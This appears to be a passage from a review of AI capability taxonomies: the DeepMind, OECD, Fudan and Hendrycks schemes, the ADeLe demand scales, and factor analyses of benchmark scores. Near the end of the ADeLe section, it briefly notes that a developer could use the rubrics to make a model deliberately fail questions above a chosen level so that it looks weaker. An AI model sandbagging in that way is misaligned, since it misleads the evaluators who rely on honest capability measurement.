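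Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of evidence than test scores, including experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Studies of patients can show that two abilities are separate even when test scores from the general population don't. There is evidence, for instance, that learning skills and learning facts can be separate abilities in humans. The wider evidence also lets the framework include some abilities that everyone has, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist, which it lists under problem solving.

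To place a system, evaluators would first test it on many tasks for each faculty, using independently checked questions that the system's developers have never seen. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. So far Burnell and colleagues have published profiles only for imaginary systems. They say that good tests are scarcest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

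Human percentiles are easy to understand, but they can't distinguish between two systems that both beat everyone in the sample. Percentiles on ten faculties can also mislead when read together. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten would match the capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but very few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are related, so the real figure must be higher, but the standard is still much tougher than "as good as a typical person".

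The framework covers a system's capabilities but not its propensities. It lists deception and persuasion as social skills, so a high score on them would mean that a system can mislead people, not that it tends to.

### Levels that experts assign

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025, after five years of work. The nine indicators cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence. The last two rate physical skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The experts also drafted an indicator for consciousness, but the OECD did not include it in the release.

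Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability. Experts assign the current level from whatever evidence they can find, which varies a great deal. For vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found about half at level 2, a substantial number at level 3 and only three at level 4. For metacognition, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen rated how much metacognition each question in three benchmarks demands, then examined how language models' performance changed as the demand rose. ADeLe, a set of scales for rating tasks, extends this approach to many other abilities. For creativity, the OECD reports that no comprehensive benchmark exists, and the experts relied on examples.

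In the November 2024 ratings, every indicator is at level 2 or 3, partly because of how the experts built the scales. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* explains that they put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained at the upper ones, so the state of the art was bound to land near the middle. A 3 for vision and a 2 for manipulation therefore don't show that AI sees better than it handles objects.

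The ratings are also based on different AI systems. The OECD rates creativity at level 3 because of AlphaZero, a game-playing system, but considers language models typical of level 2. It rates problem solving at level 2 because of symbolic planning software. Language models can take in problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the kinds of problem they could handle were closer to level 1. No single system in 2024 matched the OECD's whole profile, so someone who reads it as a description of ChatGPT will overestimate some of its abilities and underestimate others.

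Even the rule for awarding a level is unsettled. One chapter requires a system to have "most aspects" of the capability at that level, while another says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" up to it. The choice affects the language rating. The experts gave language models a 3 despite their weak reasoning and tendency to hallucinate, but the models would presumably have got a 2 under the stricter "all aspects" rule.

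The OECD planned to update the indicators for the first time at the beginning of 2026. In *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on the European Commission's Futurium website that was drawing comments by February 2026, the project team still called them a beta version and named updating them as a priority for the year. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* already uses the nine indicators, comparing AI's level on each with what each occupation requires. It finds the smallest gaps in administrative and other routine information work.

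### A taxonomy for sorting research papers

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, use their taxonomy to classify research, and don't score any AI system with it. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, started from the topics that recur in psychology textbooks. Ten research assistants then searched 50 years of literature for definitions and tests. The taxonomy that came out in July 2026 has 14 domains and 91 subskills, in three layers:

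- Primitive: perception, attention, memory.
- Constructed: language-semantic competence (literal meaning), language-pragmatic competence (meaning in context, such as irony), reasoning, emotion, theory of mind.
- Integrative: metacognition, social reasoning and interaction, planning and decision-making, creativity and innovation, cultural competence, moral reasoning.

A domain's layer depends on how early the ability develops in children and on whether other abilities build on it. Moral reasoning is above theory of mind, for example, because judging an action often means working out what the person intended. When the two criteria conflicted, Fang and colleagues gave more weight to the second. They say their process "does not independently validate" the proposed dependencies, so the layers are hypotheses about AI drawn from the study of people.

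To try the taxonomy out, Fang and colleagues screened 31,505 papers from four leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, and kept the 15,934 that dealt centrally with language models. They counted a domain as a direct target of a paper only if the paper explicitly studied it. Four domains dominate: language-semantic competence (22.3% of papers), reasoning (21.3%), planning and decision-making (13.5%) and perception (12.3%). Six were direct targets in under 2%:

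| Domain | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning and interaction | 281 | 1.8% |
| Emotion | 162 | 1.0% |
| Theory of mind | 114 | 0.7% |
| Moral reasoning | 100 | 0.6% |
| Cultural competence | 95 | 0.6% |
| Creativity and innovation | 75 | 0.5% |

Coverage within a domain can be just as uneven. All 100 papers on moral reasoning studied moral judgement, but only 11 studied whether a model acts on its judgements.

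Three language models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) labelled every paper using the same instructions, and a majority vote settled 22,922 papers. A fourth model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided the other 8,583, more than a quarter of the total. Two experts in cognitive science also labelled a sample of 50 papers, with a kappa of 0.70.

That is respectable agreement, but it appears to be between the two experts. If so, it shows that people can apply the categories, not that the models applied them correctly. The sample was also too small to check the six rare domains. It included papers that the pipeline had rejected, so if it mirrored the whole pool, about 25 of the 50 papers were relevant, and we would expect only one or two labels from those six domains combined. Large differences, such as 21% for reasoning against 1% for emotion, would remain despite a good deal of mislabelling,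 but the order of the six rare domains would not.

The mapping also gives some evidence on separation, though Fang and colleagues don't use it that way. Theory of mind and social reasoning appear together 31 times as often as they would by chance, and 62 of the 114 theory-of-mind papers are also labelled as social reasoning. Researchers may like to study the two together, but the definitions also overlap: theory of mind includes "perspective taking", and social reasoning includes "other-perspective inference". A paper on whether models can tell what another person sees could easily get both labels for one experiment, which would be jangle. The largest overlap in the data, 1,864 papers on both semantic competence and reasoning, may have a similar cause, since semantic competence includes understanding entailment and reasoning includes deduction.

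### Where each scheme puts memory

All four schemes cover memory, but they divide it differently:

| | Knowing facts | Holding information during a task | Keeping new information for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | General knowledge | Working memory | Long-term memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues | Memory | Executive functions | Learning, then memory |
| OECD | Knowledge, learning and memory | Knowledge, learning and memory | Knowledge, learning and memory |
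| Fang and colleagues | No clear place | Memory | Memory |

Burnell and colleagues count failing to take in something new as a failure of learning, and forgetting something already learned as a failure of memory. They place working memory outside the memory category because it also involves attention and sometimes reasoning. Fang and colleagues list working memory, episodic memory (for events), procedural memory (for skills) and prospective memory (for intentions), but not semantic memory (for facts).

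Where these boundaries fall can change a score. If Hendrycks and colleagues had merged their three memory domains into one, weighted the same as each of the others, memory would count for an eighth of the total instead of three-tenths. GPT-4's score would rise from 27% to 29% and GPT-5's from 57% to 65%, so the apparent progress between them would grow from 30 percentage points to 36.

The classification of hallucination varies even more. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a fault in memory retrieval, and GPT-5 scored none of the four points they give for avoiding it. The OECD's experts spread it over three scales. AI overcomes hallucinations at level 5 on the memory scale, and the relevant skill on the language scale, critical thinking, is also at level 5. But on the metacognition scale, critical evaluation of one's own knowledge is at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to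 harmonise these scales. At present, the same improvement could place a model at level 3 on one scale and at level 5, the highest, on another.

Metacognition is a basic building block in the DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues and a top-layer ability in the Fudan framework by Fang and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues do not include it as a domain. Its placement affects how an engineer diagnoses a model that is confidently wrong about a court case. An engineer who follows the DeepMind framework can treat poor calibration of confidence as a fault in its own right, while one who follows the Fudan framework would check memory and reasoning first.

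### Whether human categories fit machines

One objection to all these schemes is that machines aren't people, which Burnell and colleagues largely concede. They think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and they note that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving with lidar (laser ranging) and generating images directly. They reply that their taxonomy classifies what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. Morris and colleagues made the same choice in 2023, and Fang and colleagues say that their categories describe observable behaviour rather than a model's architecture.

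The experts who build these lists don't always judge a system only by what it does. The OECD rates memory by analysing how systems are designed and what that would let them store, retrieve and learn. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model uses a very long context window (the text it can take in at once) to make up for missing long-term storage, or a search tool to make up for unreliable recall. They object partly on practical grounds, such as cost and failure on work that lasts for weeks, but they also say that these workarounds mask the real weakness, which is a claim about how the system works. Burnell and colleagues would test the system as a whole, including its built-in tools, though they admit that a system that looks up historical events on the internet is no longer showing what it remembers. An assistant that keeps notes in a file and reads them the next morning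 might therefore pass a memory test under one scheme and fail it under another.

Even when the builders do keep to observable performance, the reply answers only the complaint that a computer has no hippocampus. Performance itself may still fall into different groups in machines than in people. A short memory test is useful for people because those who do well on it tend to do well at other things that need memory, but nothing guarantees this for AI. Fang and colleagues themselves describe "ability inversion", in which models succeed at hard problems but make mistakes on simple operations such as counting.

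GPT-4, for example, got full marks for working memory with text, yet Hendrycks and colleagues blame its trouble with long documents and proofreading partly on "imprecise working memory". Either the test was too easy, or the label covers two abilities that usually go together in people but didn't in GPT-4. Either way, the score didn't predict performance on tasks where a reader would expect it to.

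Factor analysis of AI scores can show which abilities rise and fall together across models. Fang and colleagues suggest testing their layers more directly by training a model on a lower-layer ability, such as memory, and seeing whether a higher one improves, while checking that the gain doesn't come from similar questions or overlapping training data. Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a serious weakness in any one of the ten faculties will be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. If a system scored badly on attention but still managed everything an ordinary office worker does, attention would not belong on the list, at least not as psychologists measure it in people.

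## Rating tasks on fixed scales of difficulty

The OECD's experts judged AI systems directly, whereas ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", has raters score how much of each ability a question demands. A system's level on that ability then depends on which questions it gets right. ADeLe is the most developed attempt so far to tie a list of AI capabilities to data. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), and published the final version in *Nature* under the same title (2026).

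### The scales

Zhou and colleagues started from an existing list of 14 capabilities, drawn from human psychology, research on animal cognition and AI. They kept seven that apply to language models and split some of them, which left eleven. They consider working memory and processing speed, two of the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use, uninformative about machines. They then added five kinds of knowledge and two features that make a question harder without demanding more ability:

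- Abilities: attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning.
- Knowledge: everyday, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, applied sciences.
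- Extraneous demands: atypicality and volume.

Each of the 18 demands has a rubric that describes it and its levels, from 0 (none) to 5+, with three example questions at each level as anchors.

A question is meant to be at level *l* if a group of 10^*l* people would have a 95% chance of containing at least one who answers it correctly. By this definition, about 26% of people could answer a level 1 question and 3% a level 2 question, with the share falling about tenfold at each further level. But raters work from the descriptions and anchors, without counting how many people succeed, so their ratings can differ from the definition. For example, the preprint suggests level 4 on modelling other minds for the Sally-Anne test, which asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while she was away. Most five-year-olds pass that test, so by the definition it belongs near the bottom of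 the scale.

Three of the 19 dimensions are extraneous. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question, or one like it, has appeared in books or on the internet. A model may get a familiar question right from memory. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it doesn't take better arithmetic. Unguessability is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong, so a question with four options usually scores 75. It is counted as a dimension even though it isn't a demand that a system could meet.

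### The questions and their raters

The battery contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of which appeared at AI conferences in 2024. About a third of the questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Rating each question on 18 scales takes 289,944 judgements, too many for people, so GPT-4o made them. For each judgement, it received one rubric, one question and instructions to reason step by step before giving a level.

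To check the rubrics, five people rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the r_WG index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. It is 1 when raters agree exactly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and 0.7 is usually considered good. Agreement among the five raters averaged 0.83 and was lowest, at 0.70, for knowledge of social sciences. If random ratings would fall evenly across the six levels, 0.83 means a typical spread of about 0.7 of a level. The raters then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, a structured series of rounds. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94.

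These are good figures, but the index overstates agreement on scales where most questions score 0. For spatial reasoning it was 0.89, but both the people and GPT-4o gave 29 of the 50 questions a 0, so they mostly agreed about which questions need no spatial reasoning. Individual ratings can also differ widely. For a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilisation, the people rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

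GPT-4o was also one of the models under test, so it might misrate the same questions it answers wrongly. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of this. The correlation between its rating errors and its wrong answers averaged −0.06, although it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 across scales with only 50 questions each. Ratings from another model, DeepSeek-V3, were almost as good at matching the human consensus (0.83) and predicting results. The choice of rater therefore seems to matter little among good language models, though they might all misjudge difficulty in the same way.

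### Reading off an ability

To find a model's ability in, say, natural-science knowledge, Zhou and colleagues first drop every question on which some other demand is higher. If a question rates 2 for natural science and 5 for logic, a wrong answer probably reflects the logic. They then work out the model's success rate at each level and fit a falling curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(a(d − θ)))

This is the item response curve from earlier, with the demand level d in place of an estimated difficulty. The ability θ is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time.

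For Llama-3.1-405B, the filter for natural science leaves 3,785 questions. The model answers 62% of them correctly, and its ability score is 4.3. It should therefore answer about half of the questions at level 4.3 correctly, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Adding 500 copies of the 699 hardest questions would lower its average accuracy to below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. The score would also stay the same if other models were added to the dataset, which is not true of most statistical measures of AI ability.

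The fit involves some strong assumptions. Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary data point, zero success at level 20, which carries half the total weight. No question has a rating beyond 5+, so abilities above 5, which the strongest models reach on some scales, depend heavily on that point. In practice, they also calculate ability as the area under the curve, which equals the 50% level only when the curve starts near 100%. For a weak model with a flat curve (a = 0.5) and a 50% level of 1, the area is 1.95, and the model succeeds only 38% of the time at level 1.95.

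Comparing abilities with demands can then explain a result. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the second ability is 2 and the task demands 4. This assumes that strength in other abilities can't make up for the weakness. One of their formulas for combining abilities partly drops that assumption. It applies a logistic function to each ability minus its demand, then takes the geometric mean of the results. Here the differences are 1, −2, 3 and 2, which become 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88, so the formula gives a 52% chance of success. Multiplying the four numbers would give 7%. (The full formula covers all 18 demands and unguessability.) A predictor trained on real results does better than this formula, presumably because it can learn which weaknesses cause failure.

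### Whether the 18 demands are distinct

Zhou and colleagues count two dimensions as distinct if someone could write a question that is high on one and low on the other. Most correlations between the dimensions are low or moderate, so many such questions exist. The dimension "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" has the only two correlations above 0.8, with logical reasoning and with metacognition. Zhou and colleagues point out that even at 0.8, some questions can be high on one dimension and low on the other.

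The correlations between demands are a weak test of whether the abilities are separate, because they describe questions, not AI systems. Two demands may be correlated only because benchmark writers like to combine them. Demands may also be uncorrelated across questions even though the matching abilities always rise together in AI systems. The ability profiles are better evidence. Knowledge depended mostly on the size of the model, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, even some quite small ones. Knowledge and reasoning therefore seem to be separate in these systems. Modelling other minds improved along with reasoning, which is more surprising, but only about 300 questions test it.

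### What benchmarks test

Zhou and colleagues judge a benchmark by whether it covers a wide range of levels on the ability it claims to test and whether it avoids testing other abilities. In a 2026 blog post, the ADeLe Team gave 14 benchmarks a percentage for validity. Each percentage matches the number of dimensions that the benchmark both claims to test and actually measures, divided by the number that it claims to test, measures, or both. The best score was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems. Nine of the 14 scored 0%, including Civil Service Examination, which is supposed to test logical reasoning but, according to this analysis, measures knowledge of applied and social sciences.

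A score of 0% is not as bad as it sounds, because a benchmark whose questions all require level 3 logic fails the first requirement but can still show whether a model can handle level 3 logic. It can't show how much further the model could go. The ADeLe Team also had to translate each benchmark's stated purpose into ADeLe's categories, and the benchmarks' makers might not accept the translation. For example, the team counted "temporal reasoning" as quantitative and logical reasoning.

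The ratings are more persuasive when they explain why "reasoning" benchmarks can support opposite conclusions about whether a model can reason. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solves nearly all the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style problems, it scores 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard half. GSM8K's questions are at the low end of the reasoning scales, OlymMATH's easy half is mostly around level 3, and its hard half is mostly at level 4. A single curve, with accuracy falling as the reasoning level rises, fits all three scores. By contrast, GPQA-Diamond, a subset of a larger set of expert science questions, is harder than the full set mainly because it demands more knowledge, and its reasoning demands are if anything slightly lower.

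Zhou and colleagues apply the same analysis to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, which reported that reasoning models fail at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once there are enough pieces, and took this as evidence that the models can't reason about them. Zhou and colleagues reply that extra pieces mostly add volume, while the reasoning demands stay at around levels 2 to 4. This reply depends on how the rubric separates volume from reasoning. Many people count keeping track of a long plan as part of reasoning, and under a rubric that included it, the same failures would be failures of reasoning.

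### Predicting new results

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to forecast from a question's 19 ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They tried it on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out. The score is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages that give more weight to the more accurate models. The last two rows come from the preprint:

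| Basis for the forecast | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ADeLe dimensions | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| The three extraneous dimensions | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One rating of difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Question text, using a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
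| Question text, using averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions predicts as well as the ratings do, but it took 300 hours of computing for each model, compared with four seconds for the ratings. The ratings predict better on unfamiliar tasks, and their probabilities are also more accurate. On unfamiliar benchmarks, those probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

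Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for models like GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on the ranking measure. That score is for new questions from familiar tasks, and it isn't a percentage of correct forecasts.

The hardest comparison for ADeLe is with a single difficulty rating, which GPT-4o gave when asked how hard each item was. On unfamiliar benchmarks, ADeLe's full set of 19 dimensions scores only 0.05 higher than this rating at ranking outcomes, and nearly all of the gain comes from older models that don't write out their reasoning. For the nine models of this kind, a simple average of the published scores is 0.77 with ADeLe and 0.68 with the single rating. For the six reasoning models, the averages are 0.70 and 0.69.

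Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail, and too little variety to cover all combinations of demands. That could well be right, and adding harder and more varied questions would test it. If the gap doesn't reappear, the taxonomy doesn't hold for the new kind of system.

### Whether the choice of categories matters

The OECD's indicators use a different list of abilities from ADeLe's. Comparing the two, the ADeLe Team remark that the initial choice of taxonomy "is not that relevant", provided researchers then build predictive models and use them to pick the dimensions that matter for a given system and set of tasks.

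The results only partly support this. Zhou and colleagues also tried Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort educational goals into six levels, and Miller and Tang's list of six everyday uses of language models, such as summarising and reviewing work. Both did worse than the single rating of difficulty on unfamiliar benchmarks, so the choice of categories matters. Among ADeLe's dimensions, though, six did almost as well as 19. The most useful dimensions also differed between families of models. Logical reasoning ranked second for the Llama models but wasn't in the top ten for the DeepSeek models.

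A more basic problem is that many sets of categories can capture the same information and so predict equally well. Suppose we replace the ratings for logical and quantitative reasoning with their sum and their difference. The new pair contains the same information as the old one, so a sufficiently flexible predictor would forecast equally well from either, even though nobody would call the difference an ability. Good predictions can therefore show that a set of categories captures something useful, but not that it is the correct set.

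For some purposes this doesn't matter. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will summarise its notes correctly needs a good forecast, whatever the dimensions are called. It does matter for a claim such as "this model reasons at level 4", or for the "causal" explanations that Zhou and colleagues say their method provides. If those explanations are right, raising the second ability in their example from 2 to 4 would make success much more likely. The better test is again to train a single ability and see whether the model improves only on the questions where that ability was too low. Two taxonomies that forecast equally well could differ on this test, and the one whose categories can be changed separately would have the better claim to be correct.

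### Newer systems and unreliable ones

The 15 models are now old. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, and the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the preprint. Zhou and colleagues propose rating questions already at 5+ on a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+, which would extend the scales without changing existing ratings. On the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites other researchers to add benchmarks, levels and dimensions. The questions are all text, so the battery can't measure how well a system sees or handles objects, and it measures little of how well a system acts over many steps. Zhou and colleagues also suggest adding propensities, which would need differently shaped scales.

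Another problem is that a developer could use the published rubrics to make a strong model fail every question above a chosen level, which would give it the believable profile of a weaker model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a developer could also use the same method honestly, to limit what a model will do.

Even an accurate ability level doesn't show how reliable a system is. If two systems both have an ability of 4, one with a steep curve (a = 2) would get 98% of level 2 questions right, while one with a flat curve (a = 0.5) would get 73%. The profiles that Zhou and colleagues plot would show the same ability for both.

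The curve also averages over questions, so it can't distinguish a system that always fails the same few questions from one that occasionally fails any of them. Suppose two systems each answer 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try, and each then tries every question five times. If the first system always fails the same 3%, it will get the other 97% right on all five tries. If the second has an independent 3% chance of error on every try, it will get only about 86% of the questions right on all five.

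Measuring consistency across repeated tries requires new data, but ADeLe's fits already include the steepness of each curve. A profile could therefore add the level at which a system succeeds 99% of the time. That would be level 1.7 for the system with the steep curve, while the system with the flat curve wouldn't reach 99% even at level 0.

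## Categories derived from benchmark scores

ADeLe and the expert lists use categories that were chosen before anyone looked at how AI systems scored. Other researchers start from a table of AI models' scores on different tests and look for categories of tests whose scores rise and fall together across models. They have repeatedly found one large dimension, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on almost all the others. This could mean that AI systems have something like general intelligence, or only that some developers put more work into everything than others do.

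### From a table of scores to a few dimensions

Suppose an analyst has many models' scores on three tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.75. The analyst first rescales each test's scores to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 3. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. In this example the weights are equal, about 0.58 each, and the sum has a variance of 2.5. This first component accounts for 2.5/3, or 83%, of the total variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. The other two account for about 8% each, so the analyst could replace the three columns of scores with one and lose only about 17% of the variance.

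Factor analysis instead separates the variance that the tests share from the variance specific to each, which includes measurement error. The correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so each loading here is √0.75, or about 0.87, and the factor explains 75% of the variance. The component explained more because it also included some of the variance specific to each test, so percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable.

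Three tests always yield three components, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. One rule is to keep enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, generates random tables of the same size and keeps only components larger than their random counterparts, because even random data has a largest component. The Hull method balances how well the factors fit against how many there are. Another approach is to hide some of the scores and see how many dimensions predict them best. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) did this for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, using scores from public sources, which covered 23% of the possible scores. Two dimensions worked best, and the resulting predictor had a median error of 4.6 points.

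With two or more factors, the analyst can also rotate the axes without changing how well the factors fit the data, just as a map can use north and east as its axes or north-east and north-west. The same data might yield "mathematics" and "languages", or "general ability" and "better at mathematics than at languages". Analysts usually pick the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The method is therefore better at showing how many dimensions there are than what they are.

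### The early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from the HELM benchmark collection. The researchers used the Hull method to choose the number of factors, which gave three. They named these comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance in scores. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is a good reason to treat those two as separate categories.

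The sample was very small for this kind of analysis. The fit was poor by psychologists' usual standards, although a Bayesian method better suited to small samples found much the same three factors. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. They account for nearly four-fifths of the variation in the published reasoning scores, so the factor may largely reflect what OpenAI did differently in 2022.

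Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models from a public leaderboard on the website Hugging Face, after removing near-copies from an initial 3,862. They sorted 12 tests into four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The scores did not fit this structure, since the calculation produced negative variances, which are impossible. They did fit a different structure, with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading.

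This is a rare direct test of human categories on AI systems, and the categories failed. That may be partly because of how Ilić and Gignac sorted the tests. They counted HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene, as a reasoning test. But its scores correlated at 0.45 with those on a test of mathematical reasoning and at 0.95 with those on Winogrande, which they had counted as a reading test.

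The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in humans. Ilić and Gignac suggest some reasons for the difference. AI tests often have hundreds of questions, which reduces noise, and a model doesn't get tired. The 12 tests were also less varied than a full human battery and included nothing spatial, which may have inflated the factor. They therefore called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence".

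Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, cared more about forecasting. A scaling law describes how performance improves with size or with computing power used in training. Fitting one normally means training the same kind of model at many sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead used 77 existing models from 21 families. Principal component analysis of their scores on eight benchmarks gave a first component with nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together had about 97%. Within a family, capability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute:

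S = θ log C + ν

Here S is a model's position on the components, C is its training compute, and θ and ν are constants for the family. Families therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A second equation passes a weighted sum of the components through a logistic curve to predict success on a new task. It has no separate term for compute, so two models with the same S get the same forecast even if one was trained with ten times as much compute.

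Ruan and colleagues fitted these equations to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They published their forecasting formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts did well, even on tasks such as unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. In a separate analysis, they predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of much weaker models. These results are good evidence that the components are useful for forecasting, but they don't show that the first component is a single ability.

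### Epoch's index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses one dimension by design. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It deals with a practical problem, which is that old models and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Their table had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible number. They fitted

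score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the item response curve with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. If model A and model B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, then the fit can compare A with C.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do and say they chose one for simplicity. The formula's errors show some of the differences between models that the number misses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general index of 155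 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the index to see what the single number leaves out. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive. Parallel analysis found the second component borderline significant and the rest within the range of noise. The second component had positive weights on benchmarks of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on benchmarks of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

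The name "Claudiness" is partly a joke, but it illustrates a serious problem with naming factors. Someone who saw only the weights might have called the component "agentic ability", and a taxonomy might then have listed it as a mental faculty, when it may only reflect one company's priorities. The evidence for the component is also fairly weak, because many scores were missing and Epoch filled the gaps using the scores of similar models, which could exaggerate existing similarities.

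In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a stronger general factor across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same thing. They then built three new tests from ones that psychologists use on people. Scores on the image version of one, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The puzzles may measure something the general factor misses, but at most ten models took them, and even with ten, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

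### Whether the general factor is only size

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a general factor might be an indirect measure of size. Kearns (2025) argues that it is in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which uses data from 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. An ordinary factor analysis with five factors produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the five explained together. Kearns then converted the scores to a logistic scale and let the number of parameters (a model's adjustable internal values) influence the factors. In this "structured capabilities model", the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was "illusory".

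His own results give several reasons to doubt this:

- The logistic scale alone, without any information about size, gave almost the same split: 41%, 37% and 14%.
- All three of the new factors still track size, and the model allows factors to correlate, so a general dimension could survive in the correlations between them.
- When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest dimension shrank by only a fifth.

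Model size explains part of the general factor but leaves much of it unexplained. Parameter count is also a poor measure of what went into a model, because two models of the same size may have trained on very different amounts and kinds of data.

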